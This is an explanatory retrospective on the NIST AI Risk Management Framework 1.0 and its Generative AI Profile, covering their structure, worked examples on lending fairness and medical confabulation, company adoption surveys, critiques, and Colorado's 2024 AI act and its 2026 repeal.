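# The NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 in retrospect: uptake and shortcomings

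## What the framework and its Generative AI Profile ask, 2020 to 2024

The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 and added a supplement on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, in July 2024. NIST is a non-regulatory agency in the Department of Commerce. It publishes measurements, standards and guidance, but cannot fine a company or order a product off the market. State legislators later wrote the framework into some of their laws. NIST is now revising it.

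### The mandate and the drafting

Congress ordered the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress passed over a presidential veto, according to *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The provision, now in the U.S. Code, gave NIST's director two years to work with companies and other federal bodies on a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". So Congress decided the framework would be voluntary, and NIST could not have written binding rules under this mandate.

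Congress also specified much of the framework's content. NIST had to provide practices for building trustworthy systems, assessing them and reducing their risks. It had to define terms such as explainability, robustness and fairness, align the framework with international standards where appropriate, and supply case studies of organisations implementing it. NIST could not require anyone to use a particular technology product.

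NIST developed the framework through a formal request for information, a concept paper, two drafts for public comment, three workshops and many smaller meetings, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported that the process took 18 months. NIST published the framework 25 days after the statutory deadline. The 2023 document does not include the case studies. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, examples of use are on a separate online Resource Center, which the agency launched on 30 March 2023.

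### Four functions and 72 subcategories

NIST defined risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The core of the framework is a catalogue of outcomes that an organisation should reach to control such risks. The catalogue has four functions, divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|---|
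| Govern | 6 | 19 | Sets policies, roles and training, keeps an inventory of its AI systems, deals with suppliers |
| Map | 5 | 18 | Describes a system's purpose, setting, users and likely effects |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | Tests the system and tracks its risks over time |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | Decides whether to proceed, ranks and treats risks, monitors the system in use |

Govern applies to the whole organisation, and the other three functions apply mainly to individual systems. NIST expected most users to put Govern in place and then begin with Map, which should give them enough knowledge to make an initial decision about whether to build or deploy the system. They are then supposed to repeat the work as the system's uses and risks change.

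The subcategories describe end states rather than procedures. GOVERN 1.6, for instance, calls for a mechanism to inventory AI systems but leaves the organisation to decide what kind. NIST wrote that the catalogue is not a checklist and that some users may select only parts of it. An organisation that applies ten subcategories and one that applies all 72 can therefore both correctly say that they use the framework.

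The Playbook, an online companion to the framework, lists suggested actions for reaching the outcomes. It is also voluntary. NIST planned to update it often and review readers' comments on it twice a year.

What all this activity should produce is a trustworthy system, and NIST listed seven characteristics of one:

- validity and reliability: the system does the job it is meant for, and does it consistently
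- safety: it does not endanger people, property or the environment
- security and resilience: it withstands attacks and copes with unexpected events
- accountability and transparency: people can find out how it was built and used, and who made the decisions
- explainability and interpretability: people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means
- privacy: it protects personal information and people's control over it
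- fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias in check

Validity and reliability are the base for the other characteristics, since a system that gives wrong answers is a bad one even if it is secure and transparent. The characteristics can also conflict. A more accurate model may be harder to interpret, and techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which may in turn affect fairness. NIST wrote that analysis can expose such tradeoffs but cannot determine how to resolve them, so the organisation has to decide that itself, openly and in a way it can justify.

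### What NIST left to the user

The framework is for organisations of any size, in any sector, with any kind of AI. That breadth partly explains its largest omission, which is that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the level of risk an organisation is prepared to accept. NIST reasoned that the acceptable level depends heavily on the application. It said organisations should follow any limit already set by law or industry rules, and define a "reasonable" tolerance of their own where none exists. NIST conceded that while questions about risk tolerance remain unresolved, a risk management framework may not yet be of much use in some settings.

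NIST wrote that when an AI system is about to cause serious harm, is already causing it or could cause a catastrophe, its development and use "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation has the risk under control. This is the closest the framework comes to a red line, though the organisation itself judges whether it has reached it.

NIST also acknowledged that it had no measure of whether using the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy. It listed evaluations of the framework's effectiveness among its future activities and encouraged users to do their own in the meantime. It warned that the framework alone would not create the incentives or accountability that risk management needs, which depend on commitment from senior leaders. It expected to formally review the framework, with input from the AI community, no later than 2028.

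### A worked example: MEASURE 2.11 and a credit model

A lender might use a model to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying a loan, and approve everyone who scores above a cut-off. Under MEASURE 2.11, the one-sentence subcategory on fairness, the lender would evaluate fairness and bias, "as identified in the MAP function", and document the results.

The work therefore starts under Map. The lender writes down what the model is for, which laws apply and whom it might harm (MAP 1.1), then estimates how likely and how serious each harm is (MAP 5.1). Suppose one risk is that the model treats one ethnic group worse than another. The lender chooses a metric for that risk (MEASURE 1.1), records its test data and tools (MEASURE 2.1), and involves people who did not build the model in regular assessments (MEASURE 1.3). It ends up with a file containing the risk, the method and the result, but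 the framework does not require it to submit that file to anyone.

The choice of metric is open and can determine the result. Three measures are common. Demographic parity compares the share of each group that the lender approves. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay. Equalized odds compares them both among people who would repay and among people who would default. The following figures are invented for illustration.

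| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 720 (90%) | 540 (90%) |
| Approved, of those who would default | 40 (20%) | 80 (20%) |
| Approved overall | 760 (76%) | 620 (62%) |

This model shows no disparity by equal opportunity or equalized odds, but it shows a gap of 14 percentage points by demographic parity. Better engineering would not remove the conflict. Let *t* be the approval rate among people who would repay, *f* the rate among people who would default, and *p* the share of a group that would repay. The group's overall approval rate is *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If *t* and *f* are the same for groups A and B, the gap in approvals is (*t* − *f*)(*p*A − *p*B), here 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. It vanishes only if the two groups repay at the same rate or if the model approves people who would repay and people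 who would default at the same rate. The lender has to choose which kind of equality to pursue, and any of these choices satisfies MEASURE 2.11.

In practice, the lender also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so part of the table would be guesswork. NIST listed missing "ground truth" of this sort among the ways AI differs from ordinary software.

Even if the lender reports the 14-point gap, the framework lets it decide whether that gap is too large. NIST called for human judgement in setting both metrics and "precise threshold values", and MAP 1.5 has the organisation determine and document its own risk tolerances. The same model would therefore pass at a lender with a tolerance of 15 points and fail at one with a tolerance of 10. Anti-discrimination law still binds both lenders, and GOVERN 1.1 requires them to understand and document what the law demands, but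 that limit comes from outside the framework.

Someone must then act on the result. Under GOVERN 2.3, executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risk. MANAGE 1.1 calls for a determination on whether development or deployment should proceed, but doesn't specify who makes it. MANAGE 2.4 calls for a mechanism, with assigned responsibilities, to deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. None of these subcategories names an office or gives the analyst who found the gap a right to halt lending, and no subcategory makes a bad result under MEASURE 2.11 an automatic trigger for a shutdown. A careful lender would supply these missing details and end up with a serious control, but a careless lender could produce a complete set of documents without changing anything.

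### The Generative AI Profile

Framework 1.0 barely covers generative AI. NIST mentioned generative models as one type of system a user might be mapping, and noted in an appendix that earlier guidance could not deal with the risks of generative AI. However, NIST planned supplements called profiles, which apply the framework to one technology, sector or use, and named large language models as a possible subject.

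President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 turned that possibility into an assignment. Section 4.1(a)(i)(A) directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to develop a companion to the framework for generative AI. By NIST's own summary, the order also called for work on secure software development, synthetic content, international standards and testing environments. The companion is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), with the subtitle *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. It sets out twelve risks that generative AI either creates or makes worse:

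- easier access to information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false content that a system presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- leaks and misuse of personal data
- environmental impacts, chiefly from the energy that training and operation consume
- harmful bias, and outputs that are too uniform
- poor arrangements between people and AI systems, such as over-reliance or emotional entanglement
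- damage to information integrity, including disinformation at scale
- information security, both as help for attackers and as a new target for them
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content, including sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults
- opaque or badly vetted components from third parties

NIST limited the list to risks that already had evidence and left out what it called speculative risks from more advanced future systems. Some of that evidence is now dated. On biological weapons, for example, NIST relied on research that found language models of the time gave minimal help beyond what a search engine provides.

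The profile groups its suggested actions under the framework's subcategories and gives each a code. For example, GV-1.1-001, the first action under GOVERN 1.1, is to align the organisation's development and use of generative AI with applicable law. The profile also tags each action with the risks it addresses, so readers can search the tables by subcategory or by risk.

The Generative AI Profile lists actions for 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories. The 23 left out include MAP 1.5, GOVERN 2.3 and MANAGE 1.1, which in the lender's case cover its risk tolerance, its executives' responsibility and the decision to proceed. NIST built the profile around four themes from a public working group (governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure) and said it might add more subcategories later.

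The profile is more specific than the framework on some of the points the lender found vague. Under MEASURE 2.11, NIST named demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity as metrics to use "where appropriate" for business processes that rely on generative AI. The framework had named no metrics, though users must still choose between those that conflict. Under MANAGE 2.4, NIST suggested that organisations write specific criteria for deactivating a system, review them regularly, and escalate incidents to their risk management authority when a system meets those criteria.

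### From the April draft to the July text

NIST released a draft of the profile on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June. The final text, released on 26 July, differed from the draft most in length. The draft had more than 400 actions, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden's Executive Order*, and the final text had just over 200, according to NIST's accompanying release, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*.

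NIST probably didn't drop a risk between the draft and the final version, although the count in the two releases went from 13 to 12. *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order* (Miller, 2024) reproduces the draft's headings, and there are already twelve of them. NIST did change how it grouped the risks. The draft had "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations" and "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization". In the final version, NIST put hateful content with the dangerous and violent material and kept bias and homogenization together under a separate heading.

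Miller reported that in the draft, NIST marked some entries as "foundational" and described these as the minimum set of actions to take. The final tables have no such marking. Halving the number of actions made the profile easier to use, but the less visible removal of the label matters more for anyone applying it, because a small firm that can carry out only twenty actions has no guidance on which to choose.

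### Following one risk: confabulation

NIST chose the word "confabulation" over the more familiar "hallucination" partly because some commenters objected that "hallucination" attributes human traits to machines. It attributed confabulation to how generative models work. A language model predicts the next word from statistical patterns in its training data, and a likely continuation can be false. A model may also produce reasoning or citations that appear to support a wrong answer. NIST gave the example of a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment.

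Eighteen actions carry the confabulation tag: three under Govern, ten under Measure and five under Manage. A hospital that wants software to summarise patient records would apply the main ones roughly as follows.

Before approval, the hospital sets minimum performance thresholds and includes them in its go/no-go procedure (GV-1.3-002). It tests the vendor's claims with empirically validated methods (MS-2.3-002) and does not generalise from anecdotes or narrow trials (MS-2.5-001), so a high score on a medical licensing exam would not be enough. Staff check the sources and citations in the system's output before launch and during use (MS-2.5-003). The hospital also tests the system in realistic conditions, because controlled tests can miss problems that appear on a ward (MS-4.2-002).

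Once the system is running, the hospital monitors it for confabulation (MG-4.1-002) and records errors, near-misses and harm (MG-4.3-002). If the underlying model performs outside the limits the hospital has defined, the hospital retrains it or takes it out of service (MG-3.2-009).

NIST tagged no action under Map with confabulation, even though two of the most relevant actions, comparing outputs with known facts (MP-2.3-001) and using fact-checking techniques (MP-2.3-003), are there. It tagged both only with information integrity, so a hospital that searched the tables for confabulation would miss them.

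These instructions are sensible and more concrete than anything in the 2023 framework, but they include no error rate, even as a starting point. The hospital decides whether to tolerate one false statement in a hundred summaries or one in ten thousand.

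## Company adoption and its effect on practice, 2023 to 2026

Companies do not have to tell NIST that they use the framework, so there is no official count of users. Estimates come from surveys and from the companies themselves. In these estimates, "adoption" can mean that a company knows about the framework, says that it aligns with it, carries out its subcategories, or has less risk as a result. There is less evidence for each of these than for the one before. Survey figures exist for awareness and declared alignment, mostly from firms that sell or promote governance products. The figures on practice are indirect, and no study seems to have measured risk at real companies before and after they adopted the framework.

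### Awareness

The most detailed figures on awareness come from the 2025 AI Governance Survey by Gradient Flow, a technology newsletter and research publisher. The survey collected 351 responses online between February and May 2025. Pacific AI, an AI governance company, sponsored it. Both firms recruited respondents through their newsletters, so the respondents were probably more interested in AI governance than most managers.

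Thirty percent of respondents said their development teams had learned about the framework. It was the most common answer, just ahead of state privacy laws at 29%, but none of the laws and standards was widely taught. Among technical leaders, such as engineering managers and vice presidents, the figure for the framework was 40%.

Gradient Flow also reported that small companies (500 employees or fewer) have "14% familiarity with most major standards". This probably means that for most of the standards, about 14% of small companies reported some education on each one, though it could mean that 14% of small companies know most of the standards. Either way, the figure represents roughly 15 people, because only about 110 respondents came from small companies.

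### Declared alignment

AuditBoard's *Benchmarking AI governance* (2025) is the source of the best-known adoption figure, reporting that 49% of the organisations surveyed were "aligning with" the framework. AuditBoard, which sells audit and compliance software, and the research firm Panterra surveyed more than 400 professionals in governance, risk and compliance. "Aligning with" could describe a company that has worked through all 72 subcategories or one that has just set up a committee. The sample also leaves out companies with no compliance staff, so the share among all US companies is probably lower.

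Another claim is that 40 to 60% of Fortune 500 companies use the framework. It doesn't seem to be based on a survey. It appears to trace back to *What is the NIST AI Risk Management Framework?*, an explainer from the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, which describes the framework as the most widely adopted AI governance standard in the US. That may well be true, but the most widely adopted standard could be used by 20% of companies or by 80%.

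The academic evidence is also thin. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) cites a 2025 article by F. H. Kolo as evidence of a gap between awareness of the framework and its adoption. The title of Kolo's article mentions "RMF adoption in mid-sized enterprises" but not AI. RMF is also the usual abbreviation for an older NIST framework on the security of information systems, so the article may be about that framework instead. The gap probably exists, but the citation is weak support for it.

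Some companies have described how they have used the framework, but NIST's web page of endorsements links to only one such description, from Workday, which sells software for human resources and finance. Workday's chief technology officer, Jim Stratton, called the framework "a concrete benchmark" for the company's approach to AI governance and expected it to help maintain customers' trust. Stratton's statement includes no example of a product that Workday changed, delayed or withdrew as a result. Workday had also worked with NIST on the framework since early in its development, so the company had reason to praise it.

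A company that already has an AI governance programme can truthfully declare alignment with the framework without doing anything new. Two of the larger AI developers, Google and Microsoft, described existing programmes when they welcomed the framework just after its release. Google told NIST that it had built a governance programme "aligned with the AI RMF approach", and Microsoft said that it was already carrying out impact assessments and tests under its own Responsible AI Standard.

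### Practice

Any effect on practice has to be measured from a low starting point. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on what large companies reported in 2022, the year before NIST published the framework. Of these companies, 76% reported making commitments on AI ethics, employing AI ethics staff or engaging in thought leadership, but only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents. The paper calls implementation of recommended practices "sporadic and selective at best" and warns that at worst it could make harmful practices look legitimate. Because the figures predate the framework, they can't show whether it solved the problem NIST set out to address.

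To make progress measurable, Dotan and colleagues turned the framework into a questionnaire of 60 statements covering all the subcategories. Each statement describes a verifiable action, such as regularly evaluating and documenting bias in the company's AI systems (MEASURE 2.11). The evaluator scores each statement and records the evidence. A company with several AI systems can score them separately and skip statements that do not yet apply, such as those on monitoring a product it hasn't launched. Dotan and colleagues tried the questionnaire on startup leaders, investors, ethics experts and members of NIST's own team, and left company case studies to later work. Published scores from a few hundred companies would answer the question that the 49% figure leaves open.

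A second baseline comes from *Responsible AI Management*, for which Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz surveyed US companies between February and July 2023, in the framework's first months, with funding from Cisco. Nearly 90% of respondents agreed that companies should invest meaningfully in managing AI responsibly, but most said their own programmes were at an early stage, and a majority called their company's way of making ethical judgement calls "ad hoc". The survey drew only 75 usable responses, mostly from large companies, although one privacy association alone had emailed it to 35,000 people. Hirsch and colleagues warned that companies with weak programmes may have been less likely to answer, in which case the results overstate how well companies were managing AI.

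Larger surveys of specific practices had appeared by 2025. The table lists some of their results with the subcategory closest to each practice. The match is approximate, since a company can keep an incident playbook without knowing about MANAGE 4.3.

| Practice | Nearest subcategory | AuditBoard | Gradient Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role or office for AI governance | GOVERN 2.1 | no figure | 59% |
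| Risk assessment | MAP 5.1 | 44% | 45% |
| Model documentation | MEASURE 2.9 | 25% | no figure |
| Monitoring of AI in use | MANAGE 4.1 | 45% | 48% |
| Incident response playbook | MANAGE 4.3 | no figure | 54% |
| Tools for reporting AI incidents | MANAGE 4.3 | no figure | 16% |

The two surveys roughly agree where they overlap, which is mildly reassuring given how differently they recruited respondents. In AuditBoard's survey, 49% of organisations were aligning with the framework and 25% kept model documentation. Even if every organisation that documented its models was also aligning, about half of the aligning organisations lacked the documentation that MEASURE 2.9 calls for. The framework lets users be selective, so these companies weren't misreporting anything, but a customer or investor who hears "we align with NIST" can't infer that the company has documented how its models work.

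Gradient Flow noted that its yes-or-no questions did not measure how thorough a playbook is, and suspected that very few companies have a good one. It also gave the share of small companies that monitor AI systems in production as 9% in its summary of findings but 29% in its closing discussion. Both are far below the overall 48%, but because they conflict, neither can be treated as a firm number.

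The 9% of large companies that documented data and models in 2022 cannot be meaningfully compared with AuditBoard's 25% in 2025, because the samples and questions differ too much. Even if documentation did increase, the cause could have been the arrival of generative AI in ordinary offices, the EU's AI Act or customers' demands rather than the NIST framework.

In June 2026 Netrio, an IT services company, published a poll of 401 US technology leaders at organisations with 200 to 5,000 employees. AI was in production or widespread use at 82% of them, but only 26% said it was "scaled and governed" across the enterprise. These figures concern AI governance in general, so they don't show how many companies adopted the framework or whether it changed their practice.

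The broadest academic evidence has the same limit. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of industry practitioners, published up to August 2025. It found that awareness of responsible AI had grown, the work had become more professional, and companies had adopted more toolkits and guidelines. Practitioners still lacked training and consistent support from their organisations, and found that general-purpose tools did not fit their particular products. The review is more independent than the vendors' surveys, although five of its nine authors list Microsoft Research as their affiliation. Questions about effects remain open because 106 of the studies relied on interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

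### A simulated lender

Simons and Broniatowski came closest to testing whether using the framework reduces risk, but with simulated employees. They had the language model GPT-5.5 play four roles at a consumer lender: an enterprise executive, a line executive, a middle manager and a system owner, who is responsible for the system day to day. Each role dealt with two AI systems: a conventional model that scores loan risk and a language-model copilot that helps staff assess applications.

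The experiment posed three problems for each system: a weakly justified borderline decision against an applicant, an apparent disparity affecting a legally protected group, and staff who had drifted from the intended workflow and relied on the system too much. Four roles, two systems and three problems made 24 combinations, with five responses to each, for a total of 120. Every prompt supplied the framework and asked the model to apply it from its assigned role.

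A language model then used a fixed rubric to score each response on governance value and plausible risk reduction. A response had governance value if the work it described would improve the organisation's ability to notice a problem, decide what to do about it and correct it. Writing a policy or building a dashboard was not enough. To count as plausibly reducing risk, a response also had to describe a concrete mechanism that would make harm less likely or less severe.

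All 120 responses got full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into tasks for that role and identifying who was responsible for what. Governance value, however, appeared in all 30 responses from enterprise executives but only 18 of 30 from line executives, 6 of 30 from middle managers and 3 of 30 from system owners. The system owner is much like the analyst in the earlier credit example, who could find a problem but not halt lending.

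The type of system had little effect on governance value but a large effect on risk reduction, which was plausible in 17 of 60 responses for the scoring model and 5 of 60 for the copilot. Simons and Broniatowski attribute this difference to what they call structural fit, or how well the framework matches the system as people use it. A scoring model has thresholds, validation results and error rates that someone can adjust or check. With a copilot, much of the risk depends on what staff notice, how they write up a case and how far they trust a draft. The table shows the results out of 20 responses for each combination of system and problem.

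| System and problem | Full structural fit | Governance value | Plausible risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model: weak justification | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| Scoring model: group disparity | 20 | 13 | 8 |
| Scoring model: drift and over-reliance | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| Copilot: weak justification | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Copilot: group disparity | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Copilot: drift and over-reliance | 16 | 7 | 0 |

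The disparity cases did best on governance value, probably because lenders already have legal and compliance channels for discrimination. The most worrying result is in the last row. The simulated employees could usually describe how staff had come to over-rely on the copilot, but none of the 20 responses contained a convincing way to reduce the resulting risk.

These results don't measure what real lenders do, and Simons and Broniatowski limit their claims to the scored outputs. The p-values in their analysis measure how consistently one model answers a set of prompts, not how common the pattern is among companies. A language model did all the scoring. Every simulated employee had the framework, so the experiment can't show what the framework added; a system owner without it might have scored the same 3 out of 30, or zero.

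The result by rank also follows partly from the scoring. A response counted as strong only if it was strong on all four parts of a chain, including a connection to somebody with the authority to change something. Executives have that authority by definition, so Simons and Broniatowski read the result as evidence about where authority lies rather than evidence that executives reason better. A single written answer also can't show that real system owners can phone the chief risk officer, or persist for three months until someone listens.

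The simulation is more useful as a source of hypotheses, and the surveys give some support to its hypothesis about authority. In AuditBoard's sample, 96% of organisations said their board or executives were engaged in AI governance to some degree, yet 44% named unclear ownership as a leading barrier. Fewer than 15% blamed a lack of tools, a finding that AuditBoard, as a software vendor, had no commercial reason to publicise. The simulated employees always knew who could make a decision. If many real employees don't, real companies may find it harder to act on the framework than the simulated lender did.

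### The charge of weak bite, and the reply

Critics argue that the framework's design made it unlikely to change much. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, object that companies are free to ignore it and that NIST set no acceptable level of risk. They also note that it covers AI of every kind, whereas they are concerned with the most advanced systems. They want regulators to set risk limits and require developers of high-risk AI to prove that they stay below them. Their model is nuclear power and similar industries, where reactor designers, for example, must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. For AI, they suggest an illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons.

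Under such a rule, the lender in the earlier example could not pass by choosing a tolerance of 15 points. But a limit only works if someone can tell whether a developer has met it. Engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands a large language model, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. A numerical limit could also generate paperwork if there is no reliable way to estimate the number.

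A separate weakness is that organisations can't be certified against the framework, as they can against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. A certificate wouldn't prove that a company's AI is safe, but it would at least mean that an outside auditor had checked the company's practices.

Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) were more favourable towards using the framework for the most capable models. Their paper, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, compared three ways of organising risk management and advised developers to begin with the one based on the framework, because it was the most detailed. They still found that it lacked agreement on which categories matter most for such developers and a catalogue of specific safeguards. NIST's cybersecurity catalogue has about 1,000 safeguards in 20 families. The Generative AI Profile later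 supplied some of the detail but did not set priorities among the categories.

Some laboratories wrote their own rules for when to stop development. In the 2023 policy that Wasil and colleagues describe, Anthropic committed not to develop models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse until its security was good enough to make theft by non-state attackers unlikely. This rule is more specific than the framework's instruction to stop when catastrophic risks are present, which does not specify a capability or a safeguard. But Anthropic's rule, like the framework, was voluntary, and the company judged its own compliance.

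Supporters reply that Congress asked for a voluntary guide, not the regulation the critics want, and they see flexibility as the framework's main merit. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, told NIST that the framework was detailed enough to build on and that implementation would probably differ by organisation and system. CTIA, the wireless industry's association, praised NIST for aiming for something "flexible, voluntary, and pro-innovation". Workday valued the common approach the framework gave companies.

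The claim about a common language holds up fairly well, and Wasil and colleagues accept it. Dotan and colleagues based their questionnaire on the framework because companies can't easily compare results when each uses its own scheme. Ee and colleagues used it to examine the voluntary commitments that leading laboratories made in July 2023, and found gaps in review before deployment and in monitoring and incident response afterwards. These uses are mostly by specialists, though, and in Gradient Flow's survey 70% of respondents did not report that their development teams had learned about the framework.

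The case for flexibility is weaker. When NIST published the framework, the chief executive of Credo AI, a governance company, predicted that it would be especially valuable to small and medium businesses with little expertise. By 2025, medium-sized companies were doing about as well as large ones in Gradient Flow's survey, but small companies were well behind. Only 36% of small companies had a role or office for AI governance, against 62% of large ones, and 55% had a policy on AI use, against 77%. The framework didn't cause this gap, since small companies have fewer people for everything. But it offers a long list of options without ranking them by priority, which is most useful to companies that can pay someone to choose among them.

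Critics haven't shown that a binding framework would have worked better either. The surveys found weak practice under a voluntary framework, but none compares similar companies under the two regimes. In Gradient Flow's survey, 45% named pressure to get products to market as an obstacle, 34% a lack of budget and 33% a lack of knowledge. A legal duty could counter the market pressure by making it expensive to rush, but it wouldn't supply the missing knowledge. It could also lead companies to produce the required documents and do nothing more, which is why Deng and colleagues urge regulators to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance.

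Simons and Broniatowski propose that NIST's guidance specify, for each activity, which decision the activity should improve, who interprets the result, whose authority is needed to act on it and what that person can do. NIST could make this change without new powers. A lender that followed such guidance would have to decide in advance who can suspend a credit model.

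## State laws that cite the framework, 2024 to 2026

A voluntary document can gain legal force in four ways. Legislators can require companies to run a risk programme and judge it against the document, give companies that follow the document a defence, or make companies disclose whether they follow it. Even without a new statute, a court can treat the document as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Colorado adopted both a programme requirement and a defence in 2024, then voted in 2026 to drop them. Texas has a narrower defence, and California and New York rely on disclosure. Secondary accounts often understate how hard it is to qualify for the protections.

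### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems, defined as those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on race, age, sex and other protected characteristics.

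Deployers also had to run a risk management programme that was reasonable given the company's size, its AI systems, the data they processed and a recognised risk framework. The act named the latest version of NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, but it also allowed an equivalent framework or one that the attorney general designated. Because NIST's framework was used to judge whether the programme was reasonable and its contents were not themselves legal duties, a deployer that skipped one of the 72 subcategories would probably not have broken the law by that alone.

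Besides running the programme, deployers had to assess each system's impact at least once a year, check annually that it was not discriminating, notify consumers, explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal. Some small companies were exempt from the programme and the impact assessments, and banks whose regulators already imposed equivalent rules counted as compliant.

Under the framework alone, the lender in the earlier example can keep its file on the 14-point gap to itself. If the lender were not a bank, Colorado's law would have let the attorney general demand its risk policy and impact assessments. The law would also have required the lender to report any unlawful discrimination caused by the model within 90 days of discovering it.

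The act gave companies two protections with different conditions. Under one, a court hearing a suit by the attorney general would presume that a deployer had used reasonable care if it had complied with all its duties under the deployer section and any rules the attorney general had added. The framework was relevant only to the duty to have a risk management programme, so a lender with an excellent NIST-based programme but no impact assessment would not have earned the presumption. A lender that earned it could still lose if the attorney general produced enough evidence of carelessness. Developers could earn a similar presumption by meeting documentation and disclosure duties that did not involve NIST's framework.

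The other protection was an affirmative defence, which a company could use even if it had violated the law. The company had to prove that it had discovered and cured the violation through feedback it had encouraged, an internal review, or adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance" with both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, with an equivalent framework, or with one the attorney general had designated.

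Several accounts failed to convey these conditions. HR Dive, a trade publication, told employers they might have the defence if they discovered and cured violations *or* complied with a recognised framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law*, a law firm's summary, described the two protections as "strong safe harbors", which seems generous. A company that followed NIST's framework carefully but first heard of a violation from the attorney general would have had no defence. A company that found and fixed the violation itself but followed only NIST's framework would also have struggled to use the defence. It could have argued that NIST's framework alone was an equivalent, but the act required an equivalent to be "another" recognised framework.

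It was also unclear what complying with NIST's framework would mean, because the framework isn't a checklist. The attorney general had the power to settle this by rule. Both protections applied only to actions by the attorney general. Private parties could not sue under the act, and a company they sued under another law could not rely on either protection.

### Delay, lawsuit and repeal

When Polis signed the act, he warned that it created a "complex compliance regime" and asked legislators to amend it, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The main duties were due to begin on 1 February 2026. In August 2025 Polis called a special session, but lawmakers could not agree on amendments and only moved the date to 30 June 2026, as Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado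 AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports. By then Polis was also worried about the cost to state and local governments.

In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block the act. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to delay enforcement, and the court granted a joint motion from him and xAI. Davis Wright Tremaine quotes the order, which bars Weiser from enforcing the act for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session.

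Within weeks, on 14 May, Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It does not refer to NIST, ISO or any other risk framework. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk programme, the impact assessments, the presumption and the affirmative defence. From 1 January 2027, deployers must instead tell people when automated technology will materially influence an important decision about them. After an adverse outcome, they must explain the technology's role within 30 days, let people correct inaccurate personal data and, as far as commercially reasonable, offer a human review.

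The closest provision to a safe harbour in Colorado's new act gives companies 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks it is curable, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This provision expires in 2030, and following a risk framework does not help a company qualify. Guides that still list a safe harbour for companies using NIST's framework are based on the 2024 text.

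It is unclear whether the 2024 act ever took effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) wrote that it would not, but section 5 of the new act repeals the old one only from 1 January 2027, and nothing in the new act postpones the old one beyond 30 June 2026. On a literal reading, the old duties and defence therefore applied during the second half of 2026. This makes little practical difference because only the attorney general could enforce them. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended and xAI's suit was continuing. Weiser had scheduled a hearing for 26 October on rules for the new act. Probably no company has needed the defence.

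### The case for and against the repeal

Supporters of the repeal argued that the 2024 act was too complicated and expensive. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), another law firm's account, connects the repeal to a wider fear of overregulation. It cites the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and an agreement in the European Union to delay parts of its AI Act. A bipartisan committee recommended the changes, which passed 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. The evidence that risk programmes change what companies do is weak, which also helps the supporters' case.

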